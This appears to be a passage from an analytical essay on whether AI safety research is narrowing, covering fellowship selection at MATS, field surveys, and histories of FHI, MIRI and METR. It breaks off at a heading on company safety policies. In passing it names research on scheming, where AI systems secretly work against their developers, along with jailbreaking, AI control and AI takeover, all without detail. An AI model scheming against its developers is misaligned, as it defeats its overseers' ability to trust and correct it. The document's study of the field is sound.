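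Research directions can also lose support because of bad results. Sparse autoencoders, which split a model's internal activity into parts that people can interpret, became one of the most popular methods in interpretability. In 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team published negative results from practical tests of them and announced that it was giving the method lower priority. The decision fits an explanation based on shared learning better than one based on copying. It doesn't show why the method became popular, but that popularity evidently didn't stop the team from acting on the evidence.

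### Systems already in use

Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) argued in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* that too few researchers study what happens after a company releases a model, when millions of people use it for things its developers never tested. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from five companies and six American universities, dated January 2020 to March 2025. Of these, 1,178 were about safety and reliability.

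Only 4 percent of the company papers and 6 percent of the university papers dealt with areas such as medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion and copyright. The companies had just six papers on how AI affects people's behavior, and neither group had any on addiction to chatbots or relationships with them. Strauss and colleagues also found that companies had largely left research on ethics and bias to universities.

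The 4 and 6 percent are shares of all generative AI papers, most of which have nothing to do with safety. Judging by the study's other figures, these areas seem to make up roughly a sixth of the safety papers, which sounds much less like severe neglect. Strauss and colleagues also relied on short lists of keywords. For medicine, they searched for hospitals, clinicians and health insurance, so they would have missed a paper that mentioned only patients and doctors. The finding about addiction and relationships is more worrying, because teenagers' families were already suing a chatbot company over these problems.

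According to Strauss and colleagues, companies avoid this research because the results could hurt sales or help someone sue them, and because their safety teams inherited a preoccupation with catastrophic risk. But universities have no such products to protect, and their share was only slightly higher. A third explanation in the study, that only companies have records of how people use their models, fits universities better. If so, university researchers may study unreleased or artificial settings because they can get data for them. Strauss and colleagues belong to a project that campaigns for companies to disclose more, so this explanation suits their cause, but it is also plausible.

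Company research may influence what academics choose to study. Company papers had an average of 78 citations, compared with 22 for university papers. The difference might reflect quality, resources or prestige, and only prestige would make it a case of imitation.

### Safety and ethics

Researchers in AI ethics also want to prevent harm from AI, but they have focused on problems such as discrimination, surveillance and unaccountable decisions. If AI safety groups are becoming more alike partly because they work only with each other, there should be few links between the two communities.

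*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* measured co-authorship between AI safety and AI ethics researchers in 6,442 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. It used keyword lists to classify papers and authors as safety, ethics or mixed. It reports that 83.1 percent of collaborations stayed within one community, and that the most connected 1 percent of authors were on 58 percent of the shortest chains of co-authors linking the two communities.

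Both figures make the division look deeper than it probably is. Among authors with at least two papers, 51 percent were mixed. The study's separate figures for safety researchers (73.5 percent) and ethics researchers (68.2 percent) produce exactly 83.1 percent if one ignores every collaboration that involves a mixed author. The headline figure therefore seems to leave out the people most likely to work across the divide. The well-connected 1 percent would have been on 53 percent of the chains even if the labels had been random, because most research networks depend on a few busy people for their connections.

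Authors who stuck to one subject still tended to collaborate within it. Only 17 percent of collaborations among them crossed subjects, whereas about half would have if they had chosen collaborators without regard to subject. But an author counts as mixed after using a single keyword from each list, so the true size of the mixed group is uncertain.

AI safety and AI ethics researchers have mostly worked apart, but their papers have become more alike, mainly because safety papers came to resemble ethics papers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) traced this change across 1,780 safety papers and 1,770 ethics papers in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*. They used a language model to turn each title and abstract into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then measured how close the two groups were in each year. Both groups now cover unreliable benchmarks, opaque models and weak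 governance, and ethics researchers have started to study jailbreaking, where users trick a model into ignoring its rules.

This is a small piece of evidence that research can converge without close collaboration. Both communities may have turned to the same language models and run into the same problems. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh suggest that the convergence in the most recent years may come from researchers in both fields using AI writing tools that make their prose sound the same. They also sorted all the papers by hand according to the risks they address. Comparing those categories year by year would be a better test of convergence, because a writing tool can change an abstract's style much more easily than its subject.

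## How people enter the field and what they say about it

Counts of papers don't show why researchers chose their subjects. DiMaggio and Powell thought training and hiring were part of the explanation. Few universities treat AI safety as a separate subject, so many newcomers learn it in short courses and fellowships run by people already in the field.

### From a course to a job

Newcomers usually enter the field in three steps. They first take an introductory course, or one like ARENA that teaches the programming skills for experiments on neural networks. They then do a research project under a mentor. SPAR, a program that people can do remotely and part-time, listed 137 such projects for spring 2026. The third step is a more selective full-time fellowship, which is the usual way to get a job at an AI company or an established nonprofit.

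Many people enter advanced AI safety programs without first doing another fellowship in the field. Among 647 current and former fellows of nine such programs, only about 12 percent had done one. MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?*, an analysis of applicants to its summer 2026 fellowship, found that the number of kinds of earlier involvement they listed, such as courses, hardly predicted whether a mentor wanted them.

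MATS is the best documented of the fellowships. Its name has changed from ML Alignment & Theory Scholars to Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security, but it still has a theory track. Fellows spend 10 to 12 weeks on research with a mentor, mostly in Berkeley or London, and some get funding for another 6 to 12 months.

MATS's first full-scale cohort had 31 fellows and seven mentors, according to its *Summer 2022*. Its largest so far had 120 fellows and 100 mentors, according to *Summer 2026*. MATS has since moved to three cohorts a year, and the latest finished on December 4, 2026. A program of this size could noticeably affect what a small field works on.

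### Who chooses the mentors

Researchers now compete to become MATS mentors. For winter 2024–25, 87 people applied and asked for a total of 223 fellows, while the program expected to take 80 fellows. MATS describes its selection process as a "chain of trust", in which staff choose advisors, advisors rate prospective mentors, mentors choose fellows, and fellows often choose their specific projects.

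MATS staff listed about 100 possible advisors, invited 30 and got 12, who came from safety nonprofits, AI companies' safety teams, policy think tanks and grantmakers. MATS generally accepted mentors with an average rating of at least 7 out of 10, then added some rated between 5 and 7 to make the research more varied. It did this partly to offset biases it suspected in its advisors. On neglected research areas, the staff paid special attention to advisors who specialized in them.

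People from established organizations largely decide who trains newcomers, though MATS has at least considered the danger of this. Interpretability researchers made up a smaller share of accepted mentors than of applicants, while evaluations and oversight researchers made up a larger share. This is only weak evidence that selection doesn't just follow fashion, since evaluations were popular too.

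MATS at first kept the advisors' names private so that they could rate colleagues honestly. A commenter objected that outsiders couldn't check the process using only statistics about the group, such as how many had worked at AI companies. MATS later named some advisors. It also said that the integrity of the process depended on its own team and primary funders. Its donors in 2024 included Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, so a funder's preferences could in principle affect the choice of mentors, though no published record shows that they have.

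### Who chooses the topics and the fellows

Mentors largely decide what fellows work on, though some give them more choice than others. Mentors work in "streams", each with its own agenda. According to MATS's *Autumn 2026*, researchers in the Anthropic stream pitch projects to the fellows, who can also pitch their own. The fellows try some out for about a week and state their preferences, and the researcher who pitched a project becomes its main mentor. The mentors of a stream on scheming (AI systems secretly working against their developers) set the direction themselves, while a biosecurity mentor gives fellows wide latitude and welcomes ideas the mentor has not considered.

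A summer agent foundations stream at MATS let fellows settle on a topic with their mentor by the second week. Someone with an unusual interest can therefore pursue it there, as long as a mentor already works on something close to it.

About 2,200 people applied to MATS for summer 2026, and about 120 got offers. To find out whether applicants were "working on AI safety for the right reasons", MATS asked them to rank the risks from AI and scored each answer by how closely it matched a reference order. Mentors later ranked 15.1 percent of the applicants who scored in the top fifth and 3.8 percent of those who scored in the bottom fifth.

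MATS attributes most of this difference to the stages of selection before mentors saw the applications, but mentors may have contributed more than that suggests. A randomly chosen applicant whom a mentor ranked had a higher score than a randomly chosen applicant whom nobody ranked about 65 percent of the time. Among applicants for empirical research who reached the mentors, the figure was still 61 percent.

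MATS's score may favor applicants who agree with the usual ranking of risks, but it probably also measures knowledge, since someone who had read nothing about AI safety would have trouble reproducing that ranking. MATS could separate the two by checking how applicants who knew the field well but ranked the risks differently fared. It has no mentor evaluations from that cohort yet, so it can't say whether people with high scores do better research.

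### The field's own credentials

DiMaggio and Powell had university degrees in mind when they wrote about credentials, but degrees seem less important in AI safety. In winter 2023–24, MATS reported that only 10 percent of its fellows had a doctorate and that nearly half were still students. In its call for autumn applicants, MATS (2026) said it looks for talent that traditional pipelines might overlook, including technical researchers who have never worked in machine learning.

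The field has developed credentials of its own. MATS (2026) analyzed applications from five cohorts and found that references from AI safety organizations were more strongly associated with selection than any other type of reference. It recommended pointing these references out to mentors. People inside the field are probably good judges of who will do well in it, but an applicant who doesn't know any of them is at a disadvantage.

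The program's standard coding test shows that a requirement can survive without much evidence that it works. In three cohorts, applicants who did well on the test were much more likely to get in, but their scores had almost no relationship with how mentors later rated them. This may be partly because few people with poor scores got in, which left little variation to measure. MATS recommended dropping the test or giving it less weight. The test had probably pushed selection towards good programmers, regardless of their ideas about alignment.

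In summer 2023, MATS found that 75 percent of fellows still saw their publication record as an obstacle to a career in alignment when the program ended. A fellow with few publications and three months to work has good reason to pick a project that will quickly produce a paper. One mentor has tried to counter this pressure by choosing people who would be happy to spend the whole program thinking.

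Hiring for permanent jobs may also favor people who share an organization's outlook. Ryan Kidd, who helps run MATS, argued that many operations jobs, such as finance and legal work, don't require deep commitment to the mission, but that leaders and people who work independently benefit greatly from it. That is reasonable, since an organization can't easily supervise people whose job is to decide what to do next, but those people also have the most power to change its agenda.

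### What the fellows work on

In summer 2023, MATS found that about a third of its fellows' final projects involved evaluations or demonstrations and about a fifth involved interpretability. In winter 2025, MATS deliberately cut interpretability's share and increased those of evaluations and of oversight and control. MATS (2025) and MATS (2026) sort the research posters from two later cohorts by track, showing the mix of research after this change.

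| Track | Posters, summer 2025 | Posters, winter 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight and control | 21 (30%) | 13 (24%) |
| Evaluations | 14 (20%) | 6 (11%) |
| Interpretability | 11 (15%) | 17 (31%) |
| Agency | 9 (13%) | 6 (11%) |
| Governance and strategy | 8 (11%) | 8 (15%) |
| Security | 8 (11%) | 4 (7%) |

The MATS posters are spread fairly evenly across six tracks. The effective number of directions, corrected for small samples, is about 5.5 for summer 2025 and 5.1 for winter 2026. Interpretability's share doubled between the two, but some of this may be relabeling. Several of the winter interpretability posters were about whether a model's written reasoning can reveal its intentions, and in the summer MATS had put much of the similar work under oversight and control.

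In both MATS cohorts, more than a tenth of the posters were in the Agency track, which includes agent foundations. Agent foundations made up only 1 percent of the safety papers at the big machine learning conferences. The comparison is a little unfair because the track also covers topics such as cooperation between AI systems. Even so, MATS seems to have been more open to theory than the conferences have.

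The six broad tracks may also differ less in their methods than in their topics. Many of the posters in the first three rows describe experiments on current language models. MATS's leaders have acknowledged a shift from theoretical to empirical mentors and think it has been good for the program. Critics object that many fellows now know a lot about machine learning and little about why AI might be catastrophic. The researcher John Wentworth makes a similar complaint about recruitment to the whole field. Later cohorts will be harder to compare because MATS now puts most experimental work into a single "Empirical" track.

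### Where fellows go

As of November 2026, MATS reported that 75 percent of its alumni from before 2026 were working in AI alignment, transparency and security. MATS doesn't say how many of them work for AI companies. A 2025 alumni survey is little help because its categories overlap. In one cohort, 94 percent of respondents counted as working at an AI safety organization and 100 percent at a leading AI company.

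It seems to have become easier to get a job at an AI company. MATS followed up with fellows who had extended their stay in spring 2024. Most had hoped to join one of the leading companies, but MATS found no clear case of someone who had planned to do so and succeeded. The Anthropic stream now tells applicants that its fellows often find long-term research jobs at places such as Anthropic, Redwood and OpenAI.

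In a survey of MATS alumni about what they had gained from the program, 32 mentioned better research or technical skills, 30 a stronger résumé, 24 professional connections, and 21 a reference from their mentor. Skills were the most common single answer, so MATS's conclusion that alumni named them less often than networks and credentials is true only if the other three answers are added together. The survey was voluntary and probably attracted the more successful alumni.

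MATS says that about 10 percent of its alumni have co-founded AI safety startups, including Apollo Research and Timaeus. Timaeus researchers later helped launch Resolution, whose founders complain about uniformity in safety research. MATS would probably have produced fewer groups like that if it only reproduced its mentors' agendas.

### How mentors could pass on their agendas

A fellowship could narrow the field without anyone wanting it to. Advisors give high ratings to prospective mentors whose work they respect. Those mentors propose projects close to their own work and choose applicants with the skills for them. The fellows need a paper and a reference, so they finish something their mentor can vouch for. Some then join the mentor's organization and become mentors themselves. After a few rounds, the unusual topics could disappear.

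MATS has most of the data it would need to find out whether it passes mentors' agendas on to its fellows or broadens the range of problems they work on. About 63 applicants for summer 2026 were put on a waiting list, and many of them must have been much like the people who got in. Someone could look up both groups in two years. If the fellows had moved towards their mentors' topics and similar people from the waiting list had not, the program would be passing on agendas. It would be broadening the fellows' work if more of them than of the waiting-list group were working on problems that no mentor had offered.

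Another useful study would follow the fellows whose mentors MATS accepted to add variety. If these fellows dropped their mentors' topics because nobody would hire them to continue, a varied set of mentors would not be enough to produce a varied field.

### What the field's leaders want more of

In February 2026, the organizers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders working on catastrophic risks, surveyed upcoming attendees. Fifty-nine respondents agreed to have their answers published. The survey asked them to pick up to three of 14 fields that most needed significantly more resources. Only 15 percent picked technical AI safety research, which came tenth. The top choices were advocacy; policy and governance; advocacy aimed at companies; and relations between China and the United States.

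The question was about extra resources, so a leader who thinks technical research is vital but relatively well funded could sensibly have picked something else. The answers also don't show which kinds of technical research the leaders would support. One respondent wrote that "most existing AI safety fellowships act as internship programmes for the labs" and wanted more effort to recruit experienced people who could start organizations.

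Respondents agreed most clearly about AI-enabled human takeovers, in which a person or small group uses AI to seize power, with 43 of the 59 (73 percent) wanting more work on them. Respondents leaned very slightly towards less work on takeovers by misaligned AI, mainly because of those who expected human-level AI after 2032.

A commenter argued that the organizers had effectively selected these answers in advance by inviting people partly for their outlook, then giving them a reading list in which prominent members of the community called for more work on human takeovers. The commenter guessed that the people invited represented about 30 percent of thinking about AI safety and existential risk. An attendee considered five other schools of thought, including MIRI's and that of campaigners for a pause in AI development, and thought about half were decently represented.

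One of the organizers replied that many people had probably answered before they read the memos or saw the full agenda, though the organizer lacked complete data. After the first few recommendations, attendees' votes had determined which memos were most prominent. Memos about the risks of AI that obeys its owners did well, while some of the organizers' own picks got fewer votes.

This answer is fair for the reading list, and the organizers could strengthen it by comparing early responses with late ones. It is weaker for the invitations, because only people they had invited could vote. The survey is therefore decent evidence of what one influential network wants, but poor evidence for the field as a whole.

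Even people in this network, who went to the same meetings and wanted similar projects funded, disagreed widely about the danger. Their estimates of the chance that humanity would go extinct or permanently lose power before 2100 ranged from 5 to 95 percent, with a median of 25 percent.

### What researchers thought in 2024

AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* reports an early 2024 survey of about 125 alignment researchers. They were most enthusiastic about evaluations and interpretability and least about theoretical work. Yet they generally thought that the field was not on track to solve alignment and that its existing research did not cover the range of plausible approaches well.

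These views are compatible, since a researcher can believe that interpretability is the best single bet and still think that too many people work on it. The answers could also reflect pressure. AE Studio suspected that researchers liked evaluations and interpretability because progress there is more tangible, measurable and prestigious, but the survey didn't test this.

The survey also asked people to predict their colleagues' beliefs. This can reveal a kind of conformity in which people go along with a view that most of them privately reject, because each thinks the others hold it. Something like this may have happened with forecasts. Respondents generally did not expect human-level AI within five years, but wrongly thought that their colleagues did. However, they accurately predicted their colleagues' views on research directions, which counts against the idea that alignment researchers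 secretly disliked the popular agendas.

AE Studio had an interest in the survey's result. It pursues neglected approaches itself and said that most of them would fall into the unpopular theoretical category, so a finding that the field covers too little supports its own work. It was open about this and published the anonymized data. A bigger problem is that it recruited almost everyone through posts on the online forums LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum. Anybody working on alignment could take the survey, but researchers who don't read those forums probably never heard of it.

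The forums may make people think alike. Ahmed and colleagues (2024) studied how the community's members build shared ways of thinking through forums, prize competitions and forecasting. A prize can work much like a grantmaker's call for proposals, since the sponsor sets the question and picks the judges. On a forum, readers' votes help determine which arguments a newcomer sees first. *Studying People to Study AI* cites earlier work by Ahmed and colleagues for the criticism that close ties to effective altruism and related movements have made AI safety ideologically uniform and excluded outsiders.

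### Methods that researchers avoid

*Studying People to Study AI*, published in August 2026, reports a survey of 93 people and interviews with 17, all working on AI safety or ethics, about why so little research in these areas involves human participants, a possible gap in methods. Respondents in every discipline wanted to do more research with human participants than they did, which suggests that something other than their own preferences held them back.

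Respondents mostly reported practical obstacles. On a scale from 0 to 4, lack of time averaged 2.6 and lack of funding 2.3, while effects on their careers averaged only 0.9. The career score would likely be higher if people conformed mainly because they feared for their careers. But technical researchers also saw less value in human methods than social researchers did, and they collaborated less across disciplines, so training probably affects what people want to do.

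Mentors appear more important in the interviews than in the averages. Some junior researchers described supervisors who opposed work with human participants or saw no value in it. A doctoral student planned to "shoehorn in" what they considered important while making the thesis look like ordinary AI research. This is an individual version of the decoupling that Meyer and Rowan described in organizations, and anyone classifying the thesis by its title would miss it. Another researcher avoided human studies because they feared theorists would dismiss such work as women's work.

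*Studying People to Study AI* also claims that AI safety fellowships share the field's narrow methods, but it didn't measure this. There are at least some exceptions. For example, a MATS fellow in winter 2026 presented a study of American public opinion about AI. Most of the paper's respondents were academics, and its interviewees had volunteered, so they were probably more interested in human research than their colleagues. The results may not apply to company safety teams at all.

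### What people can report about their own conformity

Surveys and interviews can show what people say they believe, which obstacles they have noticed, and whether they understand their colleagues' views. An account like the doctoral student's is good evidence of pressure because the student knew about the pressure and was working around it.

People are much less reliable about where their beliefs came from. A fellow who arrives undecided, spends three months with an interpretability researcher and leaves convinced that interpretability is promising will probably credit the evidence. That may be correct, but three months with a theorist might have left them equally convinced about theory. Mentors' opinions don't settle why a fellow's beliefs changed either. MATS's *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* describes mentors rating fellows separately on skill, execution, knowledge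 of AI safety and commitment to the mission, but the four ratings rise and fall together. A high mark for commitment may therefore only mean that the mentor liked the fellow's work.

Surveys of a field also miss the people who left it. Someone who spent a year on an unfashionable problem, couldn't get a job and went back to software engineering won't be at a summit and may not read the forums. Fellowships could find some of them through old applications and ask what they had wanted to work on.

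## Histories of independent nonprofits

Organizations leave better records of their decisions than individual researchers do. They announce changes of strategy, publish budgets and sometimes write retrospectives when they close. These records often show whether a new agenda came before or after new money, and what reasons people gave at the time. They can't show what would have happened if a funder had refused or a host had been more supportive. People who took part in the events also usually write the histories, and decisions tend to look more deliberate in hindsight.

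### The Future of Humanity Institute

Nick Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute began in 2005 with three years of funding from James Martin, an IT entrepreneur, and was part of Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy throughout its existence. The main insider account is *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* by Sandberg (2024), who worked there almost from the start and warns that the history is not unbiased.

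The institute conformed most when it had little money. In its first years it had three salaried researchers besides Bostrom, and they felt under strong pressure to write papers that other academics would recognize. A European Union grant paid for work on the ethics of human enhancement. The researchers did the work the grant required and used the funding to protect time for questions they cared about more, which is close to what Meyer and Rowan called decoupling. Later the reinsurance company Amlin supplied about a fifth of the institute's income up to 2016, in return for research on risk in the insurance business. Sandberg considers this work useful but "not a natural fit".

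The institute's turn to AI looks more like learning than a response to funding. In 2009 Bostrom began a book about existential risks (threats to humanity's survival or long-term potential), and the chapter on AI outgrew the rest. The institute hired technical AI safety researchers in 2011 and 2012, but its funding rose substantially only after Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out in 2014. Open Philanthropy's two large grants followed in 2017 and 2018. Martin's school at Oxford had given the institute a second round of money in 2011, but that money was for studying long-range technological change in general, which allowed work on AI without requiring it.

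Open Philanthropy's 2018 grant of £13.3 million was the largest donation the philosophy faculty had ever received. The institute grew to around 40 people, who could form their own teams with wide autonomy. But the faculty controlled hiring, and a large part of the grant remained unspent. It was nearly impossible to hire senior researchers from other disciplines or anyone without a conventional academic background. After both the funder and the university had approved one small grant, it took 308 emails to get the money into the institute's account.

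In 2020 the faculty froze the institute's hiring and fundraising. Its largest team, which studied AI governance, left the following year to escape the restrictions and became the independent Centre for the Governance of AI. A researcher who had run a COVID-19 forecasting project found a philanthropist willing to fund its expansion, but the university's rules made the money too difficult to accept.

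DiMaggio and Powell's prediction about dependence, usually associated with funders, applies here to the host university, which could stop the researchers from spending the funder's money. The funder was generous and left them free. The institute once asked Open Philanthropy to press the university's vice-chancellor for more autonomy on its behalf, and the request was poorly received.

It is unclear how far the faculty objected to the research itself. In *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, Niel Bowerman, a former assistant director, told Ough that the faculty valued well-cited papers in prestigious journals, while the institute valued "cool ideas that could improve the world". This would be normative pressure, since the two groups had different professional ideas of good work.

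The institute was also difficult for the university to work with. Ough, writing in a magazine that Open Philanthropy funds, reports that the institute's staff used the wrong email system, travelled without risk assessments and once left the faculty paying for a visitor's forgotten SIM card. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had worked there, wrote that it "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". Owen Cotton-Barratt, who ran its program for young researchers, resigned in 2021, telling Bostrom in a letter that he delegated badly and put his own research ahead of relations with the university. Sandberg lists neglecting university politics among the institute's failures.

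In January 2023, a racist email that Bostrom had written in 1996 became public. The university suspended him while it investigated, and in August it told him that it did not consider him a racist. According to Bostrom, the university later said that the email had nothing to do with its decision to close the institute.

Oxford closed the Future of Humanity Institute on April 16, 2024. In a statement printed in The Oxford Times, the university mentioned only a regular review of "the best structures for conducting our academic research". Bostrom says he was told that Oxford lacked the capacity to manage the institute. In its closing statement, the institute blamed "increasing administrative headwinds". None of the stated reasons concerns the subject or quality of the research.

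The Global Priorities Institute, a more conventional institute in the same faculty, was founded in 2018. It studied related questions but published widely in peer-reviewed journals and sent its trainees to leading economics departments. Ough noted that it was "more academically legible" and had survived the faculty's bureaucracy. It also closed, at the end of July 2025. Its website gives no reason, so the closure can't show much about the faculty, but it does weaken the idea that conventional research would have saved Bostrom's institute.

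The faculty's pressure in the final years seems to have shrunk the institute without making its research more conventional. Its published goals changed little over 15 years, and it was starting work on the moral status of AI systems even as staff left. The pressure acted more like selection than like imitation or obedience. Staff had considered leaving Oxford or moving to the physics faculty, but they valued the university's name. Bostrom now wishes he had "pulled the plug" in 2019 or 2020.

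### MIRI's change of mission

MIRI has changed direction several times, most drastically at the start. MIRI (2024) recalls that its founders set out in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, assuming that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky decided that this assumption was completely wrong, and MIRI turned to alignment around 2003. It spent roughly 2006 to 2012 building communities interested in rationality and existential risk, took up agent foundations in 2013, and moved to more engineering-heavy research in 2017. In December 2020 Nate Soares, who then led MIRI, wrote that this last push had "largely failed".

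After two years of looking for a better plan, MIRI made policy and public communication its priorities in 2023. It now wants an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. In June 2024 it parted with its agent foundations team.

Lost funding is a poor explanation for the change. According to MIRI's end-of-year update (2024), it started to scale back alignment research in late 2020 and 2021, and it received major donations in both years. It spent between $5.4 million and $7.7 million a year from 2019 to 2023, and after its 2019 fundraiser it didn't need to hold another in that period. It expected to finish 2024 with $16 million in reserve, enough for just over two years. The new strategy made its income less certain, since its leaders did not know how many of their old donors would pay for policy work. These are MIRI's own figures, and a donor could still have applied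 pressure privately.

A loss of confidence fits the dates much better. Soares gave up on the main research program nearly two years before ChatGPT appeared. MIRI's leaders thought that no one, including themselves, had made much progress relative to what was needed, and that most of the field was working on topics that avoided the central difficulties.

MIRI's leaders had long considered policy even less promising than research, and they turned to it only after people's reactions to AI in 2023 changed their minds. Yudkowsky's article in *TIME*, which called for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs, was the magazine's most-read page for a week. Prominent AI scientists began to warn of extinction. Malo Bourgon, MIRI's new chief executive, attended a Senate forum that Senator Chuck Schumer opened by asking the guests how likely they thought a doomsday scenario was. MIRI's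 *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) reports that its leaders had become more pessimistic about solving alignment in time and relatively more hopeful about governments.

Short timelines probably added urgency. In a fall 2023 poll of most MIRI researchers, the median forecast was that general AI would arrive in 9 years. The mean was 14.6 years, partly because one person expected it to take 52. A single poll can't show whether these expectations had recently shortened, and MIRI's leaders say they already thought AI was close before GPT-4 surprised some of them. Time seems to have mattered more in the decision about agent foundations. According to a MIRI newsletter, Soares and Yudkowsky had come to doubt that the work would produce significant results "within the relevant timeframes".

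This record contains little evidence that MIRI imitated its peers. Most of the field was moving towards experiments on language models, but MIRI's leaders put communication first. One staff member dissented in the strategy update, arguing for more empirical research and technical work on safety standards, which would have brought MIRI closer to other groups.

Whether MIRI learned from evidence is more contentious. In the comments on a fundraising post by MIRI (2025), a critic pointed out that its case for doom was originally about AI that programmers would write by hand, and had barely changed now that AI systems learn from data instead. A MIRI employee replied that the argument had never depended on how the AI was built. The critic has a point about MIRI's beliefs, but MIRI did abandon its own research when it judged that it wasn't working, which few organizations do while they still have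 money to continue.

MIRI has become somewhat more conventional in form. Like many policy groups, it has a communications team and a technical governance team that answers government consultations. American tax law limits how much lobbying a charity can do, so MIRI works with organizations that have other legal structures. This legal limit is a coercive pressure, but only on MIRI's form. Its demand for a halt remains far from what most policy groups ask for. MIRI has also resisted pressure to justify itself in the usual way. When a reader asked for a list of outputs and budgets, an employee answered that MIRI wanted the freedom to try odd projects without "exhaustive justification of each one", and that donors who preferred a clearly defined product should give it less. MIRI can take this attitude because it has loyal donors.

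### What became of the agent foundations team

MIRI considered giving its agent foundations team a new focus, or letting it continue as a separate group under MIRI's legal umbrella with its own restricted funds, but decided against both. Abram Demski, a member of the team, wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024) that he had been out of work for over a month and had not yet secured a grant. Much of his research time that year had gone into the decision process and then into applications. He set up a page where readers could support him directly.

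One commenter on MIRI's announcement thought the separation could help both sides, because MIRI could take more controversial political positions and funders who disliked those positions could still support the theoretical work. Gillen's *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team* lists Demski and two other former MIRI researchers, Scott Garrabrant and Sam Eisenstat, among the members of a team that will continue in the spirit of the old one. Resolution started only in June 2026, so the researchers took at least two years to find a new organization. A researcher with less savings or a shorter publication record might have left the field by then.

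MIRI's retreat may also have discouraged people who never worked there. A researcher whom MIRI once supported has argued that when it effectively declared defeat, many concluded that anything resembling its approach was doomed. This would partly be mimetic pressure, with others copying a prestigious organization's decision to leave an area. But MIRI's staff had spent years on these problems and may have been the best-informed people available, so their pessimism was also evidence that the approach was unpromising.

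### METR and access to models

METR began in 2022 as ARC Evals, a project that Beth Barnes led inside the Alignment Research Center. It tested early versions of GPT-4 and Claude before their release to see whether they could act autonomously in dangerous ways. The project became a separate nonprofit in 2023, while ARC continued its theoretical work. The split changed how the work was organized much more than its subject. It probably also helped both agendas continue, because a small theory group and a growing team of engineers need different managers, budgets and staff.

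METR does not accept payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although it has accepted free model access and usage credits. This policy removes the most obvious reason to please a company, but METR would find it harder to do without access to unreleased models, and it now also needs companies' internal evidence when it reviews their safety claims.

Dependence on access could shape METR's research without anyone asking it to soften a conclusion. If a company offers two weeks of access before a release, METR will naturally develop tests that take two weeks. It may prefer questions that the company's own staff also want answered, because the company is then more likely to invite it back. A study of whether a company should be training such models at all would need no special access, and might well lead companies to give METR less.

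Another, simpler explanation for METR's choices is that Barnes's group set out to measure dangerous capabilities and is still doing so, now with models that have far more of them. Comparing the questions METR asks about publicly available models with those it asks under agreements with companies could help show whether access has affected its choices. If its questions changed soon after a company widened or withdrew access, that would suggest coercive pressure, while a change after a surprising test result would look more like learning.

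### New groups with unusual ideas

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio launched LawZero in Montreal in June 2025 to build what he calls Scientist AI, a system that would explain and predict the world without pursuing goals of its own. This technical approach is unusual, since most companies are trying to build agents. The organization is much more conventional. It is a nonprofit with a famous scientist at its head and full-time researchers, and it started with about $30 million from philanthropic donors, including Jaan Tallinn and Open Philanthropy. Bengio's reputation must have made the idea easier to fund. An unknown mathematician with the same plan would probably have started with a much smaller grant.

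Timaeus started in 2023 with funding that came through Manifund, a website where selected individuals direct grants. Its researchers use singular learning theory, a branch of mathematics about how statistical models learn, to study how structure forms inside a neural network during training. Few other safety groups work on this, but Timaeus otherwise resembles a typical research nonprofit, with staff who write papers and run experiments on language models.

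ILIAD, a conference for mathematical approaches to alignment, gives such people somewhere to meet. Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, one of Timaeus's founders, helped organize the first one in 2024 at Lighthaven, Lightcone's venue in Berkeley. Participants proposed many of the sessions. A conference needs far less money than an institute because most attendees have salaries or grants from elsewhere, but this also means it can't support a researcher through five years of work on an unpopular problem.

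These groups suggest that an organization can take a conventional form and keep an unconventional agenda, as Meyer and Rowan would have expected. A board, a bank account and a page of staff biographies may even make strange research easier to support. But these are the unusual groups that managed to raise money, and any such list would omit founders with equally strange ideas who couldn't present them in a familiar form.

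### Does more organizations mean more variety?

The dataset of 323 events records 24 new organizations in 2024, the most in any year, and 7 in 2025. From 2024 to June 2026, it records 31 foundings and 8 closures or changes of mission. The field appeared to be broadening at the same time as people were complaining that it had narrowed.

The count is rough, though. The figures for 2024 and 2025 already add up to 31, which leaves none for the first half of 2026, even though Resolution launched then. The dataset also dates MIRI's founding to 2005, five years late. Part of the 2024 record may come from the compiler's more thorough search of recent years. The single total for closures and changes of mission groups the Future of Humanity Institute, which closed, with MIRI, which hired new teams.

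The compiler names 14 of the newcomers. Six work on interpretability and three on security and evaluations. The other five each work on something different: monitoring models' written reasoning, AI control, alignment among multiple agents, the danger of bad institutions becoming permanent, and LawZero's non-agentic AI. The effective number of directions, corrected for the small sample, is about 5. That is a reasonable spread, but the compiler chose these names as examples, and writers illustrating a field's growth tend to pick groups that differ.

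Organizations with the same label can also do different work. Goodfire sells interpretability tools to companies, while Simplex borrows methods from theoretical physics. Their legal forms may matter. According to the dataset, investors have put about $268 million into safety startups, and they expect a return. A company that begins with an odd idea about neural networks may have to turn it into something customers will buy, much as the Future of Humanity Institute once had to study insurance.

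Many of the new groups have between one and five people. If the 24 founded in 2024 averaged three each, they would employ 72 people, while Arb Research estimates that more than 500 work on iterative alignment alone. The new groups could each pursue a different idea and hardly change how the field divides its effort. They might still matter a great deal, because a new idea often needs only a few people at first, as when Redwood developed AI control while it was a small group.

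Splitting an organization also raises the count of organizations without adding a research agenda. The Centre for the Governance of AI and METR both took existing work with them when they became independent. Before its decline, the Future of Humanity Institute had people working on AI, pandemics, population ethics and the far future, but a dataset would count it once. MIRI stopped hosting agent foundations research but survived as an organization, so the count stayed the same. A better measure would track how many people work on each problem, who pays them, and whether they could continue if that money stopped.

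## Safety policies and safety teams in AI companies

MIRI could abandon its own research program because it had reserves and loyal donors. A safety team inside an AI company has less freedom because it depends on its employer. Companies rarely explain how they decide what resources these teams get, but they publish their safety policies, and when a team breaks up, its former members sometimes say why.

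### How the policies spread

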